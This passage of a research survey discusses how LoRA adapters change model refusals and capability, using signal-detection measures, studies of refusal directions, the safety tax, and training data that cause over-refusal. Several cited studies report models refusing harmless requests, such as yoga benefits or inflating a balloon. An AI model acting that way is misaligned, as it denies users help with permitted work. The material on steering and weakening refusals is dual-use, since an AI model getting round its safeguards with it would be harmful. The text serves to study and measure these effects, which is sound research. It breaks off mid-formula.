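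In Cacioli's data the widths were unequal in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. Dong and colleagues saw the effect of unequal widths when they tested a Qwen3-8B adapter on QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. The adapter raised d' by 0.72, but AUC fell slightly, by 0.012. A change of threshold would have looked like a large gain in capability if they had used d' alone. AUC is therefore a useful check when the model's probabilities are available, because it can be calculated without choosing a threshold.

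Both measures also depend on the test items. Laubrock's adapter, which recognised AI-written news well, did worse than guessing on short chat messages, with a d' of −0.58. The features that distinguished AI-written news from human news did not separate AI-written chats from human ones in the same way. A developer who finds that an adapter left discriminability unchanged on one set of requests therefore cannot assume that it did so on others.

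Ordinary benchmarks usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model's score can rise only because it refuses less, as with GPT-5.6-Cyber's completion rate. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the questions in a biology test and answers 80% of the rest correctly, for a score of 72%. If an adapter stops the refusals and the model does equally well on the questions it used to refuse, the score rises to 80%.

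Wording can also distort scores. In Cacioli's human check, the scoring program had marked 30.1% of correct answers wrong, often because they were wordy or used a name missing from the list of accepted answers. An adapter that made answers shorter could raise such a score without adding knowledge.

### A minimal test for an adapter

A developer who wants to show that an adapter changes behaviour without adding capability needs at least four things.

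1. **Paired items.** Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart with similar wording, so that the model cannot succeed by reacting to alarming words. Both versions of the model should answer every item with the same prompt and settings. The items should also leave room for change in both directions, because a test on which the original model already refuses every harmful request cannot show it refusing more of them.

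2. **Both error rates.** The developer should report H and F as well as d' and c. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, show why one rate is not enough. Attaching a blank picture to each request raised one model's refusals of harmful requests from 90.1% to 96.8%, which looks like an improvement in safety. But refusals of harmless requests went from 40.0% to 74.1%, and d' fell.

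3. **A capability test that counts refusals separately.** The results should give the share of questions that each version refused, the share it answered in an unreadable format, and its accuracy on the rest. The fairest comparison uses the questions that both versions answered, since otherwise one version may be attempting harder questions than the other.

4. **A control adapter.** This should have the same rank, amount of data and length of training, but without the content that is supposed to produce the effect. Dong and colleagues shuffled the correct answers. Laubrock used random labels, and also trained an adapter on an unrelated judgement in the same format. Controls can have effects of their own: in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), an adapter trained only on the format of worked solutions made arithmetic less accurate.

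Adapters trained to refuse need to be tested on harmless requests too, because they can make a model refuse more than intended. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a LoRA trained on refusals for one category of harmful request, with no examples of requests the model should answer. The model became more likely to refuse requests well beyond that category. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes adapters trained to decline questions when the image is blank or unrelated. The training setting that best stopped the model from answering such questions also made it decline the most questions about valid images.

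Overall scores can also hide losses for particular groups. In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026), LoRAs made two models much better at refusing people who asked for data they had no right to see, but both lost accuracy in the test's "supervisor" category. A developer should therefore report results for each type of user or request where there are enough test cases.

The calculation needs a correction when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Zhang and colleagues added 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, so 50 refusals out of 50 became 50.5 out of 51, or 99%. To estimate the uncertainty, they recalculated the result on many random resamples of the requests, keeping the two answers to each request together. They also had a second language model label the answers, and its labels matched the first model's on 95.3% of them. Repeating the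 test is also worthwhile, because their models gave slightly different results on a second run even with the temperature set to zero.

A small test can easily miss a real change in discriminability because its estimates are imprecise. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, an estimated d' of 2 has a margin of error of about 0.4 in either direction. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 0.13. Dong and colleagues addressed this problem by testing whether their data could rule out a change in steepness larger than 0.12. They could rule it out for two of their four models, but the data for the other two were too uncertain to decide. A developer who claims that an adapter adds no capability should likewise decide before the test how large a change would matter, and then show that the results rule out a change that large.

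## Does training an adapter add capability, or only bring out what the model already has?

An experiment on multiplication shows that an adapter can change how a model approaches a task without making it better at the task. Yet some adapters greatly raise mathematics scores, including a few that are far smaller than an ordinary LoRA. Researchers disagree about whether these gains come from new capability or from abilities the model already had, partly because they use different tests for what a model could already do.

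### Adapters that changed how models multiply

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak took two Qwen3-VL models, with 30 billion and 235 billion weights, and trained three LoRA adapters on each, one for each of three ways to multiply by hand. Long multiplication goes digit by digit and carries. Decomposition splits one of the numbers, so that 47 × 36 becomes 40 × 36 + 7 × 36. Rounding, which is quickest near a round number, turns 49 × 51 into 50² − 1. A program wrote about 1,000 worked solutions per method. The researchers trained each adapter on roughly 850 of them and used the rest to decide when to stop training.

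They then tested the adapters on 144 new problems, each chosen so that one method took clearly less work than the others. To see which method a model favoured, they measured the probability it assigned to a short description of each method as the start of its answer. With three adapters, this gave 432 comparisons with each original model.

| | 30-billion model | 235-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured method changed | 313 (72%) | 291 (67%) |
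| Answer went from wrong to right | 1 | 4 |
| Answer went from right to wrong | 113 | 117 |

Without an adapter, the models solved 49.3% and 57.6% of these problems when given them as text. If the comparisons also used text, average accuracy with an adapter was only about 23% and 31%, judging by the counts. Some wrong answers left out a partial product, such as calculating 47 × 36 without adding 7 × 36.

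Balter and colleagues conclude that the original models choose between methods better than any single imposed method does. That is plausible, since each adapter had to handle many problems that didn't suit its method. But the effects of their control adapter, trained only on format, were also almost entirely harmful. Much of the damage may therefore have come from imitating short, machine-written solutions, whichever method those solutions used. The researchers also kept the default training settings, and other settings might have done less harm.

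The change in favoured method is also only indirect evidence that the model calculates differently. Training an adapter on solutions that begin "Let me decompose" makes similar openings more probable, even if the calculation that follows is unchanged.

This experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that an adapter that changes a model's approach must also improve the model. It does not show that adapters cannot teach arithmetic, because it covers only one operation, one model family and one training method, and the training did not target the models' actual mistakes. It also does not show that the models lost the ability to multiply, since they may have kept it and used it less.

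David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They trained an adapter on mathematics questions with correct final answers but worked solutions taken from other questions. The adapter lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then compressed the adapter heavily by storing its numbers very coarsely, and the model scored 82.9%, higher than it had without any adapter. Much of the recovery came simply from making the adapter's change to the model smaller. Running the multiplication adapters at partial strength would be an easy way to find out whether they, too, were hiding an ability the model still had.

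### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. This is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means post-training in general, including training to follow instructions. As evidence, they showed that 1,000 examples could turn a pretrained model into a good instruction follower. Critics replied that scores on many tasks keep rising with many more examples. The argument was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely.

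Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. For a task T and a target score s, they define

C(T at score s | model) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least s on T when it can use the model

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or adapter weights it contains, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available, though they would need a very long one without it. A short program cannot supply much information, so the rest of the information needed for the task has to come from the model.

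No method can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, each of which sets an upper limit on that length. The pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs added little.

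The best very short programs were prompts. Somewhat longer ones contained compressed examples and trained the model on them, and only the longest contained LoRA weights. Even a small LoRA, such as a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, has three million numbers. At the usual 16 bits per number, they take up about six megabytes, which is 40 times as much as 151 kilobytes. A large adapter file is therefore poor evidence that the model learned a lot from the training.

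Some tasks did need long programs. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Once its makers had post-trained it, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. That post-training included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

How much an adapter has to supply depends on the model it is attached to. David and colleagues also found this when they looked for the smallest compressed adapter that kept 90% of the benefit of training. Across three training sets and seven models, the set that needed the largest adapter on one model did not always need the largest on another.

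A short program shows that the training did not supply a large body of knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the model could already do the task. For example, one sentence is enough to tell a model to replace every letter with the next one in the alphabet, even if it has never done so before.

### Evidence that alignment is not wholly superficial

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined superficial knowledge differently, as whatever a model could gain from a change to only its output layer, the last matrix, which turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. They trained this layer in two pretrained Llama 2 models to imitate the official chat versions.

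The new output layer reproduced all of the chat models' improvement on tests of harmful and toxic answers, but only 58% of their improvement in mathematics, on average, and 78% in truthfulness. In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The model with the new output layer set out the steps neatly, as the chat model did, but added the prices up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

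Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to the output layer. In their tests, training only that layer scored lower than other programs of similar length. Both findings can be true, since a change can be small in total and still have to be made in earlier layers. LoRA can make such changes, because developers usually attach it to matrices in every layer. The safety result does suggest that a model can become much more cautious without learning to reason better, although Llama 2 is old and may not be typical of current models.

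### When an adapter's name does not match its effect

Developers often name an adapter after its training data, and users may assume the name describes what has improved. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (Zou, 2026) tested whether that assumption holds. In the clearest case, an adapter labelled "instruction-tuned" raised the share of numerical problems with a correct final number from 13.3% to 63.2%, while an adapter trained on numerical reasoning reached only 30.9%.

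The instruction-tuned adapter did not make the model better at following strict instructions. On IFEval, the share of prompts for which the model met every requirement fell from 25.0% to 14.3%. Scores on IFBench, a second strict test, did not improve for any of three models. But scores rose on FollowBench, which measures instruction following in another way, so the label "instruction-tuned" was not entirely wrong. The mismatch between the label and the strict test results also varied with the model and the training settings, and it did not appear in one configuration of Qwen2.5-7B.

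The adapter may have raised the arithmetic score by making the final number easier for the scoring program to find, rather than by accidentally teaching the model arithmetic. When Zou required the answer to match the reference exactly, the model scored zero both with and without the adapter. Zou mentions the answer format as one possible explanation for the gain but did not test it. Counting the answers the scoring program could not read, with and without the adapter, would show how much of the gain the format accounts for.

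### Large gains from small adapters

The best evidence that adapters can improve reasoning comes from reinforcement learning in mathematics, where a program can check each answer. In Thinking Machines' experiments, models trained with the rank-1 LoRAs that matched full fine-tuning also learned to check their work and backtrack when a line of reasoning failed.

Thinking Machines explains the match by counting bits. When a model learns to imitate a worked solution, every token provides information. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, each attempt yields a single score, which provides roughly one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, which a rank-1 adapter with three million parameters can easily store. The match also depends on attaching LoRA to all the layers, not just the attention matrices.

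Other results support this. In *SRPO* (2026), a model learns partly by reflecting on its own attempts. With this method, a rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights for about nine dollars.

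Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their adapter builds its update from the strongest directions in the model's own weight matrices, mixed by fixed random matrices. Training changes only a handful of numbers, which are shared across many layers. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers by imitation raised it to 83%.

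Twenty-six bytes is too little space to store the knowledge needed for arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had this knowledge and needed only a different style, perhaps longer answers. Their tables support this. In a second set of experiments, they compared their results with another team's score of 88.2% for the same untrained model on GSM8K, which leaves much less room for a gain. Scores on harder tests still improved. Average accuracy across six tests rose from 40.3% for the untrained model to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

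The choice of model also matters. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so Thinking Machines used Llama for its main mathematics experiments. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same level.

### Is better reasoning a new capability?

One way to find out is to give the original model more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

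pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will usually fail if it tries once, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it will do far better on a single attempt, even though the original model could already solve the problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers ruled out lucky guesses by reading the original model's solutions to 25 of the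 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

One study concluded that reinforcement learning had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the weaker model could solve. This matters for adapters because developers often train them on answers written by a larger model.

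Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in an answer the gain from reinforcement learning arises. The training had raised a small Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They let the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This mixture scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

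These results suggest that the original model could do most of the task once something else steered it at the right positions. But when the researchers used the original model's own top choice at those positions, after the same opening word, the score was only 14.7%. Reinforcement learning had taught the trained model to make some choices that the original model did not favour.

Others argue that such training can create new capability. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a model that gets better at small steps it can already do can then combine them into solutions the original model did not produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities. Supporters of this view cite experiments in which the trained model still outperforms the original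 even when both are given many attempts.

A simple calculation shows why the two sides can disagree about similar models. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, and will probably fail even if it gets 256 attempts. If training makes each step 98% reliable, the model will succeed about two times in three. One could call this elicitation, because the original model could already do each step, but a person who asks the original model for the solution will almost never get it.

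The second description is more useful for someone using the model or worrying about its misuse. Capability should mean what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts, since even random text would eventually contain the answer given enough of them. That number depends on the task. A programmer with an automatic test can let a model try a hundred times, but a patient asking about a drug dose can't tell which of a hundred answers is right.

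### When "no capability gain" is a fair description

A developer can test the claim by giving the original model its best prompt, an answer format that the scoring program can read, and a stated number of attempts. The table shows how to describe the possible results on one task.

| Result | Fair description |
|---|---|
| The original model does as well as the adapted one | No capability gain on this task |
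| The original model catches up only with more attempts | More reliable use of existing capability |
| The adapted model solves problems that the original model cannot solve in any realistic number of attempts | New capability, for practical purposes |
| The adapted model does worse | No gain, and a loss of performance |

By this standard, "no capability gain" understates the effect of the multiplication adapters, which made the models much less accurate. The phrase reasonably describes most of the refusal adapters that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained, which largely avoided the loss of reasoning ability that full fine-tuning caused, although one of their models did somewhat better on reasoning tests afterwards. It would be misleading for a LoRA that doubles a model's maths score through reinforcement learning, even if the original model could eventually have found the same answers.

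A description of an adapter's effect on capability also needs to name the tasks tested. David and colleagues trained an adapter on ordinary, correct solutions to word problems. On harder mathematics, the model with the adapter was only 44% as accurate as the original model. A developer who tested only the easier problems would have missed this drop.

The purpose of the training gives some indication of whether it will add capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish training that only lowers refusals, which can leave general capability intact, from training that builds skill in a particular field. A developer who combines the two will see scores rise both because the model refuses less and because it has gained skill. To tell how much of the rise is due to skill, the developer needs to compare the result with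 a version trained only to refuse less.

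## How does an adapter make a model refuse more, or refuse less?

Training on about a thousand refusals is enough to make a model decline nearly all plainly harmful requests. So few are needed because most models can already recognise harm and refuse requests, and the adapter only has to strengthen the connection between the two. Training the model to do this without also refusing harmless requests is much harder.

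### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found a single direction in the hidden states that largely controls whether the model refuses. Pushing the hidden states along this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, writing that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

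This helps explain how a rank-1 adapter can change refusals. One direction per matrix is enough if later layers respond to it by refusing. An adapter that pushes every request equally far along that direction mostly moves the threshold for refusal. To make the model better at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones, the adapter has to push the harmful ones further.

Training can also make a model refuse less. OpenAI does this deliberately in the permissive models it offers to vetted security teams, but it can happen by accident, even when the training data are harmless.

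### Different reasons for refusing

Models refuse for many reasons besides safety, such as missing information, an incomplete question, or a request for something a language model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal in three models of seven to nine billion weights. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and a few were close to 0, so refusal does not have just one direction.

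Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The test used 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Most of the steered models refused nearly everything, and with both rates so close to their ceiling, little can be learned about how well those models told the two groups apart. The effect was milder when Llama 3 8B was steered along the direction for incomplete requests. It refused 65% of the requests it should refuse and 70% of those it should answer, so steering had made it refuse more often without making it better at choosing what to refuse.

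The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Some directions produced warnings about harm or illegality, while others made the model say that it isn't human or that it didn't understand. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar effect in Gemma, where steering changed the style of a refusal but the model still refused.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these reasons more closely. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four matched requests. One request in each set asked about something that doesn't exist, such as the phone number of a fictional person, and another asked for something sensitive, such as the number of a real one. The other two were similar requests that a model should answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of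 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most similar. The directions diverged in the last few layers, where one became associated with words about availability and the other with words about law and privacy. The researchers conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then selects a reason.

A probe trained to recognise safety refusals correctly classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58 to 63% of the safety cases, where guessing would score 50%. An adapter trained to refuse harmful requests might therefore also make a model say "I don't know" more often. Son and colleagues did not test this directly, but a developer could check by including obscure factual questions in the refusal test.

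Recognising harm and deciding to refuse also seem to be partly separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that hidden states in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly (d' = 5.01), but the direction that separated them had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the one linked to refusing. Refusals appeared to depend on the harm signal in two of the four models examined, and on moral content more broadly in a third. If a model has a harm signal but barely uses it, an adapter could improve the model's refusals without teaching it anything new about harm, much as Laubrock's adapter used information about authorship that was already in the hidden states.

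It is less clear how to fix over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks, but that when a model refuses a harmless request, its hidden states lie among those for requests it answers. If so, weakening the shared direction would not fix over-refusal. Joad and colleagues found that weakening it largely fixed over-refusal in their tests, so the effect may depend on the model or on the type of harmless request.

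### Adding refusals with a rank-1 adapter

Teaching a reasoning model to refuse often makes it worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning causes this loss because it changes far more of the model than refusing requires. When they fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on refusals, the change to most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100. If refusal depends on one or a few directions, most of that change is unnecessary and could interfere with reasoning.

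The researchers tested this on three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion weights) and one on Llama (8 billion). The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by the same thought, "I should not answer this question!" They fine-tuned all the weights in one version of each model for five passes through the data, and trained a rank-1 LoRA on another version for ten. They saved and tested both versions after every pass so they could compare the trade-off between safety and reasoning throughout training.

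They measured safety with StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate common usage policies, and had a separate model judge whether each answer was safe. They measured reasoning with the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. The models tried each reasoning problem eight times.

The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, without its large loss of accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on programming and the Llama model slightly lower on AIME, while the smallest model improved slightly across the tests. A second safety test, BeaverTails, showed the same pattern.

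The researchers then varied the adapter on the largest model. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA, so higher ranks brought no clear benefit. Adapting only the blocks that transform each token separately worked as well as adapting the attention matrices too. Within those blocks, adapting one of the three matrices was enough: the "up projection", which expands the hidden state. Adapters on 16 middle layers did nearly as well as adapters on all 48, but adapters on 16 early or late layers did worse.

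Some of the safety tax may be over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused programming problems unless the test supplied the start of the answer, so their lower scores don't prove that they had become worse at programming.

The experiment measured only refusals of harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the adapters moved the threshold for refusing or made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The adapted models can't have refused many mathematics or programming problems, or their scores would have dropped. But few of those problems look dangerous, so the results don't show how the models would respond to a harmless question that does, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The researchers also didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

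### Why surplus rank does damage

To explain these results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a much simpler system, a single matrix that has learned one task and then has to learn another. The old task stands for reasoning and the new one for refusing. The two tasks use inputs that point in different directions, apart from a little noise. Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but forgets the old one. For LoRA, provided its rank is high enough to learn the new task, they proved that

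error on the old task ≤ C × (surplus rank / intrinsic dimension of the old task) + a small remainder

C is the average squared size of the correct outputs, so it equals the error of a system that always outputs zero. The surplus rank is the adapter's rank minus the rank the new task needs. The intrinsic dimension measures how evenly the old task is spread over different directions. It is 100 for a matrix that acts equally strongly in 100 independent directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

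The damage comes from noise in the new task's inputs, which gives them small components along the directions that the old task uses. The matrix responds to these components, and because the responses count as errors, training pushes the adapter to cancel them. An adapter with only just enough rank for the new task has none to spare for this. Each surplus rank lets the adapter erase one direction of the old task, starting with the strongest. Losing one direction does little harm if the old task uses a hundred, but ruins the task if only that direction matters.

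Suppose refusing needs rank 1 and a developer chooses rank 4, a surplus of 3. If the old task has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the damage is at most about 2.5% of C according to the formula. At 15.5 the limit is 19%, and at 1.2 it is higher than C, so the formula gives no useful limit. Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated tasks with these three dimensions and found a wide range of suitable ranks at 118.5, a narrow range at 15.5 and none at 1.2.

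The theory also predicts that LoRA will fail to learn a new task spread over many more directions than the adapter's rank, with the error on that task staying close to C. Refusal suits LoRA because refusal seems to need few directions.

Reasoning is probably spread over many directions, and following simple instructions over fewer, so the theory predicts that the recipe will work less well on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The researchers tried it on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, using three language-understanding tests to measure performance, and LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. This fits the prediction, but they did not measure the intrinsic dimension of either ability. The model was also less than a quarter of the size of the smallest reasoning model they tested, which could explain the failure equally well. Testing a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned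 model of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

### Ten examples can be enough

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the safety tax in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B, another reasoning model, on DirectRefusal, the collection of refusals that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. The share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

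Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the wording of the training answers, which came from outside the model and differed from its own writing. When s1.1-7B rephrased the answers in its own words before training on them, its accuracy after training was 48.7%, and 96.3% of its answers were safe. The loss may therefore depend partly on the data as well as on the number of weights that change.

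Their one comparison using adapters used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights less precisely. When the adapter was trained on rephrased answers, 98.7% of the model's answers were safe and its reasoning did not get worse. Training on the original answers left the model's scores on all three refusal tests unchanged, as if the adapter had learned almost nothing. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not have this problem with nearly the same data. The two teams used different models, ranks and learning rates, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

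In another experiment, Xie and colleagues cut the training set to ten examples. They apparently used full fine-tuning here, as they did for most of their work, so the experiment doesn't show that an adapter would need as few examples. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Training set | Examples | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
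|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 38.3% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 48.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 18.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 56.2% |

Ten examples cannot have taught the model what counts as harmful across so many subjects, so Xie and colleagues conclude that training activated knowledge the model already had. But the model also began to refuse about half or more of the harmless questions. Much of the training's effect was therefore a large shift in the model's threshold towards refusing.

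The two R1-ACT results suggest that additional examples can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The ten-example sample contained only harmful requests, while the answers in the full set also train the model to judge when a request is not harmful. If every safe answer counts as a refusal, c is almost the same, at about −0.6 with the full set and −0.7 with ten examples, but d' is about 3.0 with the full set and only 1.0 with ten examples. The difference in d' depends on the test. On BeaverTails, the model trained on the full set still gave harmful answers to 40% of requests, and its d' is only about 0.7 higher than with ten examples.

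### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A model that learns to refuse one request also becomes more likely to refuse others that it processes similarly. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity by how much a training step on one request would change the model's response to another. Harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful were very similar by this measure, and ordinary safety training did not make them any less similar.

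Refusal rates for the two groups therefore rose together during training. One pair of examples was "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" and "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" The threshold for refusal was moving for every kind of request, so even for an unrelated question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% partway through training.

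### Training on reasons instead of refusal phrases

The stock phrases that open most refusals seem to make models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the answers in a safety training set into the stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation that followed. They then trained QLoRA adapters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying the answers to the harmful requests. An adapter trained on whole answers made Llama 3.1 8B refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon. With an adapter trained only on the explanations, the model gave instructions for the balloon but still declined to help blow up a house.

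The table gives rates for two models, along with d' and c calculated from those rates. It also includes a version in which the explanation names the specific thing requested, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal". The harmless requests were chosen to sound harmful.

| Model and training answers | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
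|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: phrase and reason | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama: reason only | 96% | 35% | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama: reason naming the request | 95.5% | 25% | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral: phrase and reason | 99.5% | 48% | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| Mistral: reason only | 95% | 24% | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral: reason naming the request | 93% | 16% | 2.5 | −0.2 |

Dropping the phrase moved the criterion in both models, so they refused less readily. Discriminability (d') improved on Llama but did not clearly change on Mistral, which answered many more harmless requests and a few more harmful ones. The d' values are rough because the refusal rates for harmful requests are close to 100%, where a difference of half a percentage point changes d' a lot.

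Further experiments suggest that the adapters had linked a repeated opening to particular words. When Kim and Kim added the refusal phrase only to answers to requests containing "money", the share of harmless questions about money that Llama answered fell from 60% to 36%. Questions about shooting, which had no such phrase in training, were unaffected. Starting every explanation with a friendly "Thank you for asking!" also reduced the share of harmless requests answered, from 65% to 45%. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one helped, but less than using none.

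Average scores on six capability tests differed by less than a point between the Llama adapters with and without the phrase. However, removing the phrase lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52.3% to 46.5%. It raised Mistral's MMLU score by about four points, so there is no consistent sign that training on reasons alone damages knowledge. A developer would still need to check their own model.

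### Separating harmful requests before training

Before teaching the model to refuse, Lu and colleagues added a stage called contrastive refinement. They trained the model's earlier layers to make the hidden states of harmful requests less similar to those of harmless requests that sound harmful. They then trained a rank-8 LoRA on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The comparison models received the same LoRA training without the extra stage.

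This improved discriminability in all three models. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests not used in training, Llama 3 8B's refusals fell from 41% to 15%, while its share of safe answers to harmful requests fell only from 93% to 91%. If those safe answers are counted as refusals, d' rose from about 1.7 to 2.4. It also rose from 1.2 to 2.1 for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and from 1.2 to 1.8 for one with 1.5 billion. Most of the improvement came from the extra stage, which changed the model underneath the adapter.

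A simpler remedy is to add the harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, to the adapter's training data. That reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 66% to 47% for the larger Qwen model, but made no difference for Llama.

Contrastive refinement lowered Llama's accuracy by two points on MMLU and six on OpenBookQA, a science test, and an AI judge preferred the refined model's answers to those of the comparison model only 46% of the time. The study also counted refusals of harmless requests by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which studied the same Llama model as Xue and Mirzasoleiman, found phrase matching less reliable for reasoning models. It also found that a model's written reasoning can disrupt simple steering of refusals, so methods tested on ordinary chat models may not work on reasoning models.

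### Refusal tokens as a dial

Each of these methods fixes the threshold during training, and an operator who wants a different one has to train again or apply the adapter at partial strength. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, made the threshold adjustable. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers that each began with a special token, one for refusals and another for normal responses. The model learned to produce the matching token first and then continue accordingly. When it is in use, the software reads the probability p that the model assigns to the refusal token, and inserts the token if

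p > T

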